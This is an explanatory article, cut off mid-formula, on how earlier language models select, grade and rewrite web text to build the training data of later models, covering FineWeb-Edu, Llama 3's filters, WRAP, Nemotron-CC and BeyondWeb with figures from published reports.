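# How earlier language models generate and filter the training data of later ones

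## The stages of training and where an earlier model can enter

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to better predict what comes next. People wrote almost all of the text used to train early models. Developers now also use existing language models to prepare training data. These models select web pages, reword them, write exercises and worked answers, and grade the new model's attempts. A model whose output becomes training text for another model is a *generator*, and the model trained on that output is its *successor*. *Synthetic data* is text that a model wrote, in whole or in part.

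The effect of an earlier model's text depends a good deal on which stage of training uses it, because the stages serve different purposes and differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before training, a small program called the tokenizer splits all text into *tokens*, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often a word or part of one. SmolLM3, an open model from the company Hugging Face, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Developers measure training data in billions (B) or trillions (T) of tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of four bytes per token, so 8 trillion tokens take up 32 terabytes.

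At every position in a text the model assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary. Training compares that forecast with the token that in fact comes next, and the penalty, or loss, at position *t* is

loss = −log p(token *t* | all tokens before *t*).

The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

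This sum is computed the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text. But because every token is a target, a model that writes a page determines every target on it, while a model that only selects an existing page determines none of them. Writing and filtering therefore need separate treatment, even where the same model does both.

### The order of the stages

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes how the largest of them learned the structure of language, and a great deal about the world, by predicting the next token over 15.6T tokens of text. After pretraining, the model does not yet behave like an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with another question. The report calls everything after pretraining *post-training*.

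Newer reports describe a stage in between, called *mid-training*, which keeps the next-token objective but uses a smaller, more carefully selected body of text. The best-documented example is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mid-training mix heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, with instruction data and worked reasoning added to prepare the model for later training. Further training on long documents then extends the amount of text the model can handle at once to about 65,000 tokens.

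Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which is next-token prediction on example prompts paired with answers to imitate. When Hugging Face fine-tuned SmolLM3, it left the user's turns and the results of tool calls out of the loss, so the model received those tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. The token count of an SFT dataset therefore somewhat overstates how much text the model learned to write.

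Many developers then add preference tuning. The training data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own attempts at a prompt rather than imitating a supplied text. A reward scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from a program that checks the answer. Olmo 3's reasoning model went through SFT, preference tuning and RL, in that order. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) instead describes a pipeline with no RL stage, which goes from SFT to preference tuning and finishes by averaging the weights of several saved versions.

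*Distillation* is a method of training a student model to imitate a teacher model, and it can be used at any stage. In the simplest version, the student trains on text that the teacher generated, which is mechanically the same as SFT. In another, the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. The loss at each position is then −Σ q(v) log p(v), summed over every token v, where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. This provides more information per position because it includes the probabilities the teacher assigned to other continuations. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates the text and the teacher only scores it, token by token.

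### How large the stages are

Vergara-Browne and colleagues collected the sizes of two open models' training stages while studying how little extra information a pretrained model needs to do a task well.

| Stage | SmolLM3 (3B parameters) | Olmo 3 (7B parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8T tokens | 5.93T tokens |
| Mid-training, including long-document training | 3.2T tokens | 150B tokens |
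| Post-training | 37.5B tokens | 45B tokens |

The developers' own reports support most of this, but they don't all draw the boundaries between stages in the same place. Hugging Face treats the first 11.1T tokens of SmolLM3 as a single pretraining run in three phases (8T, 2T and 1.1T), with the share of mathematics and code rising in each phase. Another 100B tokens of long-context training follow. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count everything after the first phase as mid-training, which gives their figure of 3.2T. Whether SmolLM3's mid-training stage was very large or fairly small therefore depends on the definition, and comparing "mid-training data" across developers requires checking what each one includes in the term.

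The 37.5B figure in the table understates how much data the model saw, because it counts only unique tokens. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 35B tokens of reasoning data (a step it seems to class as mid-training, unlike Vergara-Browne and colleagues) for four passes, or about 140B tokens. It also trained the model for four passes on the SFT set of 1.8B tokens. Including repeats, the model saw roughly 150B tokens in these last steps, four times the figure in the table.

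Ettinger and colleagues report that the 7B Olmo 3 model made one pass over a 5.93T-token pretraining mix, followed by 100B tokens of mid-training and 50B of long-context training. The 32B model stopped pretraining at 5.5T tokens, then had 100B tokens each of mid-training and long-context training. The post-training figure of 45B comes from Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who combine SFT and reinforcement learning in one total. Separate figures would have been useful here, because the model imitates someone else's text in SFT but writes its own in reinforcement learning.

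Either way, post-training accounts for less than 2% of the tokens in both models, but its influence is larger than that share suggests. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the best score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could reach was 58.4% starting from SmolLM3's pretrained version and 82.8% starting from the finished model. On a test of obeying checkable instructions, such as avoiding commas, the score rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. They attribute the gains to post-training. I would discount that somewhat if the gains were smaller, because the pretrained version appears to be the one from the end of the 8T phase, which leaves another 3.2T tokens of training between the two scores, and because they note that the post-training data included material modelled on both tests.

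Time is another rough measure. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for the 32B reasoning model, though part of those nine days went to repeated trial runs and evaluations.

### Six places where a model can act on the data

An earlier model can enter this process in six ways. The first five are listed roughly in order of increasing involvement, and the last is unlike the others.

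- It can choose text. For Olmo 3, Google's Gemma 3 models looked at the opening of each academic PDF for sensitive personal information, and rules based on their answers removed 4.9% of the documents then in the pool. Gemma wrote nothing that Olmo 3 trained on.
- It can rewrite text. Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, reworded mathematical web pages into 5.6B tokens for Olmo 3's mid-training. The content came from people and the wording from Qwen3.
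- It can write text from a prompt. The Olmo team took the 7,500 training problems of a mathematics benchmark, generated 100 similar problems for each, and then generated solutions in code and conversations about those solutions. This came to 1.14B tokens.
- It can answer instructions. For part of SmolLM3's preference tuning, Hugging Face used the answers of a large Qwen3 model as the better half of each pair and those of a very small one as the worse half.
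- It can supply *reasoning traces*, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote traces for Olmo 3 on problems whose answers a Python program could check, and the team kept only the correct ones. Generating answers and discarding those that fail a check is the idea behind *rejection sampling*.
- It can score the student's tokens, as in on-policy distillation. The teacher then writes none of the text and still shapes every token of it, which makes this the hardest case to fit into a count of who wrote what.

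Types of training data do not map neatly onto the stages of training. Olmo 3 was trained on instructions and reasoning traces during mid-training, although both sound like post-training material. Ettinger and colleagues label 20 of the 24 components of the mid-training mix as synthetic, but describe the 5.9T-token pretraining mix as natural data.

### Three kinds of generator

The models doing this work stand in different relations to the model they help to train.

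A *predecessor* is a finished earlier model from the same developer. Llama 2, for example, is a predecessor of Llama 3. Meta gave Llama 2's chat model a description of the quality it wanted, had the model judge web documents, and trained small, fast classifiers on those judgments. Llama 2 acted here as a filter, but it would also have been a generator if it had rewritten the documents.

A *checkpoint* is a saved intermediate state of a model still in training. Throughout reinforcement learning, the model's current state generates the training data. For example, the current version of Olmo 3 produces the attempts at each problem that Olmo 3 is trained on. Developers can also work in rounds, sampling answers from the latest checkpoint and using the good ones to train the model in the next round.

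An *outside generator* is a model from another developer, such as Qwen3 for SmolLM3. The European Union's template for describing training data has a question about which AI models generated a provider's synthetic data, including the provider's own unreleased models. Under that question, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists two Qwen3 models and no earlier SmolLM.

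A generator's category depends on which model is trained on its output. For their experiments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues had the 32B Olmo 3 reasoning model write ten answers to each of 15,000 prompts, and kept 37,000 answers after removing wrong ones and duplicates. They used this set to adapt both SmolLM3, for which the generator is an outside model, and the pretrained version of Olmo 3 32B, for which it is a later state of the same model.

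Predecessors, checkpoints and outside generators are worth counting separately because only a predecessor passes anything from one of a developer's finished models to the next. A checkpoint's text is used to train the same model that produced it, after filtering by whatever check or reward the developer applies. An outside generator brings in what another company's model learned. A new model could train on trillions of synthetic tokens, none of them from the model it replaces, so the total amount of synthetic data doesn't show how much one generation inherits from the last.

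Two cases do not fit this neatly. In the first, Meta used its largest Llama 3 model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. These are separate models of the same generation, so nothing passes between generations and the case belongs with the checkpoints here. In the second, Olmo 3's mid-training mix reuses 10.7B tokens of synthetic mathematics from the mix for OLMo 2, the previous model in the line. That data does pass between generations, but OLMo 2 cannot have written it, because OLMo 2 trained on it.

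## Earlier models as filters of human text

A language model that filters pretraining data helps decide which human documents a successor reads. The crawl is too large for a capable model to grade in full at reasonable cost. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started from 15 trillion tokens of cleaned English web text, roughly as much as Llama 3 trained on altogether. Developers therefore divide the work between a large model and a small one:

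1. The large model grades a sample of pages against a written instruction.
2. A small, fast classifier learns to predict those grades from the text.
3. The classifier scores every page in the crawl.
4. The developer sets a threshold and discards the pages that score below it.

The graded sample can be a tiny fraction of the corpus. Penedo and colleagues had 460,000 pages graded, about 0.003% of their corpus if a page averages a thousand tokens, and used those grades to filter the rest.

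### Llama 2 and the training data of Llama 3

Meta's use of Llama 2 to select web documents for Llama 3 is the clearest published case of an earlier model filtering its successor's pretraining text. Meta's engineers first used fixed rules to remove duplicates, adult sites and obvious junk, and Llama 2 graded only pages that had been cleaned this way. They then trained DistilRoberta, a compact model suited to classifying text, on those grades and used it to score the documents at scale.

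Llama 2 also labelled data for specialised filters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes separate DistilRoberta classifiers for code and for reasoning, trained on pages that Llama 2 had annotated. The team tuned the annotation prompts to find mathematical deduction, scientific reasoning and code mixed with prose. Another classifier, based on Llama 2, ranked documents in other languages to prioritise the better ones. In the final mix, about 25% of tokens were mathematics and reasoning, 17% were code and 8% were multilingual text.

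Meta confirms on its website that Llama 2 produced training data for its successor's quality classifiers, because earlier Llamas had turned out to be "surprisingly good at identifying high-quality data". It is harder to establish how many pages Meta would have treated differently without Llama 2. Meta also tried a classifier that looked for text of the kind Wikipedia would cite, which did not depend on Llama 2, and it compared several filtering set-ups by experiment. Its account of web filtering doesn't give a sample size, a threshold or the share of pages kept.

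### FineWeb-Edu and phi-1

Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face published the numbers for a very similar procedure. They used Llama 3's 70B chat model as the grader to produce FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token selection of educational web pages. They prompted the model to score each page from 0 to 5 by adding points. A page earns its first point for containing some basic information relevant to education, its third for being suitable for school use and introducing key concepts, and its fifth for being outstanding teaching material. The team aimed the prompt at primary and grade-school level to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers.

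The classifier uses an existing embedding model to convert each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear regression that learns how much weight to give each number. The team trained the regression on 410,000 of Llama 3's grades and tested it on the other 50,000. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU hours. The team rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept pages that scored 3 or higher, about 9% of the tokens.

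According to *GneissWeb* (2025), lowering the filter's cut-off from 3 to 2 increases the text kept from 1.3 trillion to 5.4 trillion tokens. People chose the cut-off after training small models on the text kept at several settings.

To measure the benefit, Penedo and colleagues trained 1.71B-parameter models on 350B tokens from each dataset. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, rose from 33% with unfiltered FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it rose from 46% to 57%. These are large gains for a change of data alone. They would probably be smaller on a test of casual conversation, because the filter was built to find school material and both benchmarks are exams.

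Microsoft had used the method on code a year earlier. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started with 35 million Python files and forum samples to build phi-1, a small programming model. They had GPT-4 grade about 100,000 of these for educational value to a student learning basic coding. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the grades from embeddings.

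A 350M-parameter model trained on the unfiltered code levelled off at 12.19% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, even after about 200B tokens. A model of the same size trained on the filtered code reached 17.68% after about 75B tokens. The test is small, so this is a difference of nine problems (29 solved against 20).

| | phi-1 | Llama 3 | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | GPT-4 | Llama 2 chat | Llama 3 70B chat |
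| Grader's developer | Outside | Same | Outside |
| Sample graded | About 100,000 files | Not given | 460,000 pages |
| Threshold | Not given | Not given | 3 out of 5 |
| Text kept | About 6B of 35B tokens (17%) | Not given | 1.3T of 15T tokens (9%) |
| Gain over unfiltered text | HumanEval 12.2% to 17.7% | Not given | MMLU 33% to 37%, ARC 46% to 57% |

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) calls the FineWeb-Edu procedure the dominant approach to model-based filtering since 2024. The original classifier is also still in use. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes using it to select web text with a threshold of 2.75 in the first stage of training and 3.2 in the second. Both are stricter than FineWeb-Edu's nominal threshold of 3, which was applied to rounded scores and so admitted pages scoring about 2.5 or higher. *IMU-1* also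 reports running the classifier on synthetic textbooks. Grades that Llama 3 gave to web pages in 2024 therefore still helped select training text two years later, including text written by another model.

The approach has also spread to code. *SmolLM2* (2025) includes a prompt for grading Python code on a five-point scale, again with Llama 3 as the grader, and its developers adapted the prompt to 14 other programming languages.

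For human languages other than English, the simplest approach is to repeat the procedure. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-32B graded 320,000 documents for educational value and toxicity to build the filter for a Hindi model, LilMoo. The team chose Qwen partly because its licence allowed them to publish the grades. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a French and English classifier trained on 500,000 annotated documents. Its developers used the classifier's scores to discard some documents and to weight the rest in training.

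A single classifier can also cover many languages. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, had Gemma, Mistral and Llama models grade documents in 35 languages, all with FineWeb-Edu's English prompt. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, avoided new grading by having Qwen3 translate about 5 million documents from 100 languages into English and running existing English classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's, on the translations. They then trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original text. Qwen3's translations influenced which documents were selected, but the language models were trained only on the originals.

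The version based on FineWeb-Edu raised a 1B-parameter model's average benchmark score from 38.5% to 41.4% when it kept the top 10% of documents. For an 8B model, the gain over unfiltered text was much smaller, from 52.9% to 53.2%, but the filter applied only to the last 63B training tokens, after 9.5 trillion tokens of other training.

Applying an English criterion to a hundred languages may introduce cultural bias. Sabolčec and colleagues compared their classifier with one built from data in the languages concerned, and the resulting models scored 61.6% and 61.4% on a test of cultural knowledge. This is decent evidence that the translation step did no extra damage, but weaker evidence about the criterion itself, because both models were trained on filtered text and the researchers limit their conclusion to cases where the English classifier is unbiased to begin with.

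Some classifiers learn from examples instead of grades. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish a pool of good documents from random web pages. The pool included conversations with GPT-4 and other synthetic instruction data. French text selected by a classifier trained only on Nordic languages produced a better model, on average, than French text selected by a classifier trained on French. The researchers could not determine whether the Nordic classifier had learned something general about quality or formatting that the good examples shared. If it had learned formatting, the filter may favour human pages that resemble a chatbot's answers.

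Idahl and colleagues object more generally to giving each document a single score. A legal analysis can be carefully reasoned and still make poor teaching material, while a good lesson can be full of advertising. Their small models label each document on 18 properties, such as reasoning depth and commercial bias, which developers can combine as they like. One of these models labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours on 3,936 GPUs. At that speed, developers can run a small language model on every page instead of using a simpler classifier.

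Large developers also use scores to set the proportions of their training data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes sorting crawled text into quality tiers, as the company did for its earlier Nemotron-CC corpus. These tiers and synthetic versions of crawled pages together made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion training tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion.

### A preference applied to every page

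An earlier model used as a filter changes how often each kind of human text appears in the later model's training data, but it adds no text of its own.

Suppose a crawl contains 500 explanatory pages, such as guides and encyclopedia entries, and 500 conversational ones, such as forum threads. A filter keeps 12% of the explanatory pages and 8% of the conversational ones. That leaves 60 and 40 pages, so explanatory text has gone from 50% of the corpus to 60%. In general,

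odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (keep rate of A ÷ keep rate of B),

where the odds are the ratio of A pages to B pages. Here the multiplier is 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5.

| Explanatory pages kept | Conversational pages kept | Explanatory share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 88% | 51% |
| 12% | 8% | 60% |
| 12%, then 12% of those | 8%, then 8% of those | 69% |
| 15% | 3% | 83% |

The first two rows have the same gap of four percentage points, which hardly matters when the filter keeps most pages but matters a good deal when it discards nine out of ten, as FineWeb-Edu's does. The third row shows the effect of applying two filters with the same leaning. This is realistic because the web text for IMU-1 had already passed another quality classifier before FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored it.

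A classifier's random mistakes would largely cancel out over billions of pages and leave the mix of topics about the same. But even a slight preference for one style has an effect, because it biases the classifier's decisions in the same direction on every page, and adding more pages does not dilute it.

Penedo and colleagues found shifts of this kind in their own data. Compared with FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of text about education, history and politics, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better than the one trained on unfiltered FineWeb on scientific papers from one collection (23.4 against 32.3) but worse on Reddit posts (29.9 against 23.8). It also did much worse on tweets in African American English (575 against 247) and on the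 corresponding set of white users' tweets (192 against 99). The preference for school material caused this drop on tweets even though the grading prompt contains nothing about dialect or social media.

A developer can offset or add to such shifts when setting the final mix. For Llama 3, Meta used a separate classifier to sort web pages by type of knowledge and reduced categories that it considered over-represented, such as arts and entertainment. The topics in a finished corpus therefore depend on several decisions, including the choice of quality filter.

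### People write the prompt, and the copy is imperfect

Much of a filtering model's preference for certain text comes from whoever wrote its instructions. Hugging Face chose FineWeb-Edu's focus on grade-school material, and Llama 3 applied it. Idahl and colleagues spent about two weeks on a grading manual of roughly 8,000 words, which leaves the grader less room for interpretation than a short prompt would.

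Some evidence suggests that the instruction matters more than the choice of grader, at least among capable models. Sabolčec and colleagues compared their classifier's scores, which were derived from Llama 3's grades, with new grades from Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss under a similar prompt. The correlation was positive in almost every language they tried. Replacing a predecessor with an outside model would therefore probably change fewer pages than rewriting the prompt, although the graders could still disagree often near the threshold. This does not extend to weak graders, since Ali and colleagues found that a 3B-parameter Llama model did far worse than the larger models.

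FineWeb-Edu's small classifier reproduces Llama 3's grades imperfectly, with an F1 score of 82% at the threshold of 3. F1 combines the share of selected pages that Llama 3 had graded 3 or higher with the share of all such pages that the classifier selects. If the two shares were equal, 18% of the selected pages would be ones Llama 3 had graded below 3, and the classifier would miss 18% of the pages graded 3 or higher.

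Not all of that loss is harmful. Ali and colleagues compared their graders with human scores for 511 documents, each scored by three people. After training, at least two of the three agreed on 78.5% of the documents, so the human scores are themselves a somewhat imprecise standard. On average, the small classifiers matched the human ranking slightly better than the large models that had taught them. Ali and colleagues attribute this partly to the finer scale of the classifiers' scores and partly to the underlying embedding model. Copying had apparently smoothed out some of the large models' random errors.

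Systematic errors are more likely to persist, because a classifier can learn them like any other pattern. *QuRating* (2024) reports that a model trained to rate educational value gave high scores to some pages about schools and universities that taught the reader nothing. The same error could explain part of the increase in pages about education in FineWeb-Edu, but a prompt asking for teaching material would cause some increase even with a perfect grader.

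## Rewriting web pages for pretraining

Filters as strict as FineWeb-Edu's leave developers short of text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Nemotron-CC* that near-copies make up roughly 80% of FineWeb-Edu and of DCLM, a similar corpus, so FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens contain only about 0.2 trillion tokens of distinct text. A developer training a model on 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat the same pages many times, and repetition helps less after about four passes.

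Rephrasing produces more training text from the same web pages. A language model rewrites each page while keeping its content, and a later model trains on both versions.

### How a page becomes training text

Most published methods are variations on WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training), which Maini, Seto and colleagues introduced in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). The procedure has five steps:

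1. The developer selects source pages, often using the scores that quality filters produce.
2. A program cuts long pages into pieces. Maini and colleagues limited each piece to 300 tokens, because the generator tended to lose information when it rewrote longer passages. Su and colleagues saw the same tendency and set limits between 512 and 2,000 tokens, depending on the prompt.
3. The generator, usually a small chat model, rewrites each piece as a prompt directs. The four WRAP prompts asked for language a toddler could follow, prose like Wikipedia's, terse and difficult prose, or questions with answers. Later projects added summaries, lists of facts, tutorials and tables.
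4. Another program cleans the output. Su and colleagues removed unfinished texts, texts shorter than 50 tokens, and stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:".
5. The developer mixes the rewritten pages with original ones. Maini and colleagues used equal amounts, so that their models would also learn to cope with the typos and odd formatting of real web pages.

Here is an invented example, with a gardening blog as the source:

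| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original page | Home > Garden > Blog. Hi all!! finally re-did the pond last wkend. Went for the 1mm butyl liner, £140 from the place in Ludlow. DON'T put koi in till the water's stood 2 weeks, lost three that way in 2019. Share, Print, 4 comments |
| Encyclopedia style | Butyl rubber 1 mm thick is a suitable liner for a garden pond. Water in a new pond should stand for two weeks before koi go in, because fish may die if they enter it earlier. |
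| Question and answer | Question: How long should the water in a new pond stand before koi go in? Answer: Two weeks. |
| Summary | A gardener relined a pond with 1 mm butyl for £140 and advises waiting two weeks before adding koi. |

Rewriting removed the menu text and spelling mistakes, but also some of the content. The encyclopedia version turns one gardener's bad experience into a general rule, and the reader can no longer tell that it is based on three fish. A generator might also have added that tap water contains chlorine, which is often true but isn't on the page. That claim would have come from the generator's own training, and none of the cleaning in step 4 would remove it.

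### From 85 billion tokens to 8 trillion

For WRAP, Maini and colleagues used Mistral 7B, a small model, to rewrite about 85B tokens from C4, a noisy web corpus. They then trained models of up to 1.3B parameters. On eight general tests, a 1.3B model trained on originals and rewrites averaged 49.4%, compared with 47.3% for a model of the same size that had access to twice as much original text but no rewrites. Overall, they estimated that adding rewrites made training about three times faster.

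Maini and colleagues estimated that generating the 85B rewritten tokens takes 25,000 GPU hours, while training a 1.3B model on 300B tokens takes only about 6,000 (the training speed they give implies closer to 11,000). At that size, rewriting uses more compute than it saves unless the developer trains several models on the same text. A 13B model would take about 30,000 GPU hours to train, and they expected the compute saved in a single run at that size to make up for the rewriting.

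#### Nemotron-CC

Within a year, NVIDIA had applied the idea to most of the English web. Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which Su and colleagues class 1.9 trillion as synthetic. They scored every page for quality and chose prompts based on the score. The lowest-tier pages contained a lot of noise and errors, so a language model rewrote them once in the style of Wikipedia. The top-tier pages already read well, and the team wanted more distinct text from them, so they used five prompts on each.

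| Source pages | Prompt | Tokens produced |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality (403B tokens) | Encyclopedia style | 336B |
| High quality (451B tokens) | Encyclopedia style | 373B |
| | Question-and-answer pairs | 500B |
| | Condensed passage | 158B |
| | Knowledge in textbook-like prose | 304B |
| | List of key facts | 203B |

Rewriting the high-quality pages produced about 1.5 trillion tokens, 3.4 times as much text as the pages originally held. The team didn't rewrite the middle tiers because it lacked the time and computing power.

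The 1.9 trillion figure probably overstates how much text the generator produced. Su and colleagues appended the question-and-answer pairs to the passage they came from. The 500B tokens reported for that prompt exceed the entire source text, which suggests that the count includes the human-written passages.

Mistral NeMo 12B, which Mistral developed jointly with NVIDIA, produced the rewrites. It isn't a Nemotron model, so no earlier Nemotron model generated any of this text. NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 340B was used only for grading, and its scores trained one of the quality classifiers. Su and colleagues still describe their long-term aim as a "flywheel" in which better data produces better models, which then produce better data.

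#### BeyondWeb

Pratyush Maini also led the work on BeyondWeb, a method from the data curation company DatologyAI for rewriting good web pages in many formats and styles. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and compares the resulting text with earlier corpora. Each model trained on 60% ordinary web text from the RedPajama corpus and 40% synthetic text. The 1B models trained on a trillion tokens and the larger ones on 180B. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

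| Synthetic part | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (RedPajama only) | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| WRAP, question and answer | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| Cosmopedia (generated textbooks and stories) | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-CC, from high-quality pages | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

The 8B model trained with BeyondWeb needed 23B tokens to match what RedPajama alone achieved in 180B, a speed-up of 7.7 times. It needed 66B tokens to match Nemotron-CC, a speed-up of 2.7 times.

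The ranking comes from the company that sells BeyondWeb, the top-ranked dataset, and the set-up favours BeyondWeb in two ways. BeyondWeb started from carefully selected pages, while the WRAP entry started from RedPajama's largely unfiltered ones, so part of the gap between them comes from the source pages. Cosmopedia has only 27B tokens, so the 1B model must have trained on it about 15 times. The lead over Nemotron-CC is the most informative result, because both corpora started from selected pages and neither had to be repeated.

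The same paper lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report substantial use of rephrasing or clear gains from it, but it does not say which models did the rephrasing. Its main text also does not name the model that wrote BeyondWeb, although it names the generators used in its smaller experiments.

#### Trinity Large

DatologyAI also prepared the largest synthetic corpus described so far for a released model. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 400B parameters, 13B of them active for any one token. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the model's training data: about 6.5 trillion from web pages, 1 trillion in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion of code. It produced the web part with methods that build on BeyondWeb. For the code, it selected good existing files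 and had models rewrite and improve them.

Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled proportionally from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the generated text were included once, it would make up about two fifths of the mix. Sirovatka and colleagues don't confirm this, and they don't name a generator in their description of the data.

| Corpus | Text counted as synthetic | Generator | Relation to the trained model |
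|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 85B | Mistral 7B | Outside generator |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.9T | Mistral NeMo 12B | Not a predecessor, though NVIDIA helped build it |
| BeyondWeb | Not given | Not named | Unknown |
| Trinity Large | Over 8T | Not named | Unknown |

The amount of rewritten text grew about a hundredfold in two years, while information about which models wrote it became scarcer. None of these corpora is confirmed to contain web pages that a model rewrote to train its own successor.

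### What a rewrite adds to the facts on the page

If the generator takes all its facts from the page, the successor could have learned everything in the rewritten version from the original. But training on the rewritten version helps more than training on the original again, and in one experiment it helped more than training on new pages.

Maini, Dorna and colleagues trained 1B-parameter models on 20B tokens each. A model that saw 10B tokens of good web text twice scored 45.5%, and one that saw 20B tokens without repetition scored 46.2%. A model trained on the 10B original tokens plus 10B tokens rewritten from the same pages scored 49.2%. Adding the rewritten text improved the score considerably more than adding the same amount of new human text, at least on the benchmarks used.

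Some of the gain comes from stating the same facts in fewer tokens, since web pages contain a lot of padding. When the team replaced the second copy of the web text with plain summaries, the score rose from 45.5% to 46.7%, about a third of the gain from full rephrasing.

Format accounts for more. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested prompts, generators and source pages separately. The team, mostly at Hugging Face, trained 1.2B-parameter models on 21B tokens, half original and half rewritten. To compare prompts, they always used a 1B version of Google's Gemma 3 to rewrite high-scoring FineWeb pages. The scores are averages across 12 benchmarks, and they are low because the models were small and trained only briefly.

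| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| High-scoring FineWeb pages only | 11.8 |
| DCLM pages only | 13.8 |
| Extracted knowledge | 11.8 |
| Summary | 13.0 |
| Encyclopedia style | 13.1 |
| Tutorial | 14.3 |
| List of frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Question-and-answer pairs | 14.6 |
| Table with a question | 14.8 |
| Mathematical word problem with solution | 15.3 |

Niklaus and colleagues conclude that most established prompts offer little beyond good web text, because only a few matched DCLM. But every prompt except knowledge extraction improved on the original pages that the generator rewrote, and the encyclopedia style gained 1.3 points over them. In both comparisons, prompts that restructured the page did better than prompts that reworded it.

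Much of the benefit probably comes from practice with the kind of text found in exams. The model trained with tables scored nearly 19 points higher than the DCLM model on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. It scored lower (7.7 against 9.3) on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing general data quality with a good match to a benchmark's format.

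A more conversational style doesn't explain the gains by itself. Maini, Dorna and colleagues raised the share of natural conversational pages in RedPajama from under 4% to 20% without rewriting any pages, and the average score rose from 43.2% to 44.0%. Raising the share to 50% added only another 0.1 points.

The facts in the rewritten text also probably don't all come from the original page. In the WRAP experiments, the largest improvement was on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model trained only on rewritten text scored 44.0%, against about 34% for models trained on the original pages. Maini, Seto and colleagues suggest that the generator may have corrected misconceptions while rewriting. If so, some knowledge passed from the generator to the later model, even though the generator was prompted only to paraphrase.

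The paper also argues that rephrasing cannot give a model new knowledge and only makes training faster, but the evidence is thin. Part of it comes from a group of specialised tests that includes MMLU, where every model scored between 24% and 26%, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The rest comes from a numerical similarity score, which showed that rewrites were close in overall meaning to the originals. That score would hardly change if the generator added a sentence or altered a date.

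### How much rewritten text to use

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta and Virginia Tech trained over 1,000 models to find out how much synthetic text helps. The models had up to 3B parameters and were trained on up to 200B tokens. Mistral 7B produced the synthetic text by rewriting unfiltered web pages, either in a polished, Wikipedia-like style or as questions and answers. The researchers evaluated the models by their loss on 14 varied collections of English text and on Wikipedia articles, not by exam scores.

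Training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. A mix of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text was much better, and at larger data budgets, models trained on it reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

That speed-up depends on how long training lasts. Kang and colleagues described the loss of a model of fixed size with the formula

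loss = E + B ÷ D^β,

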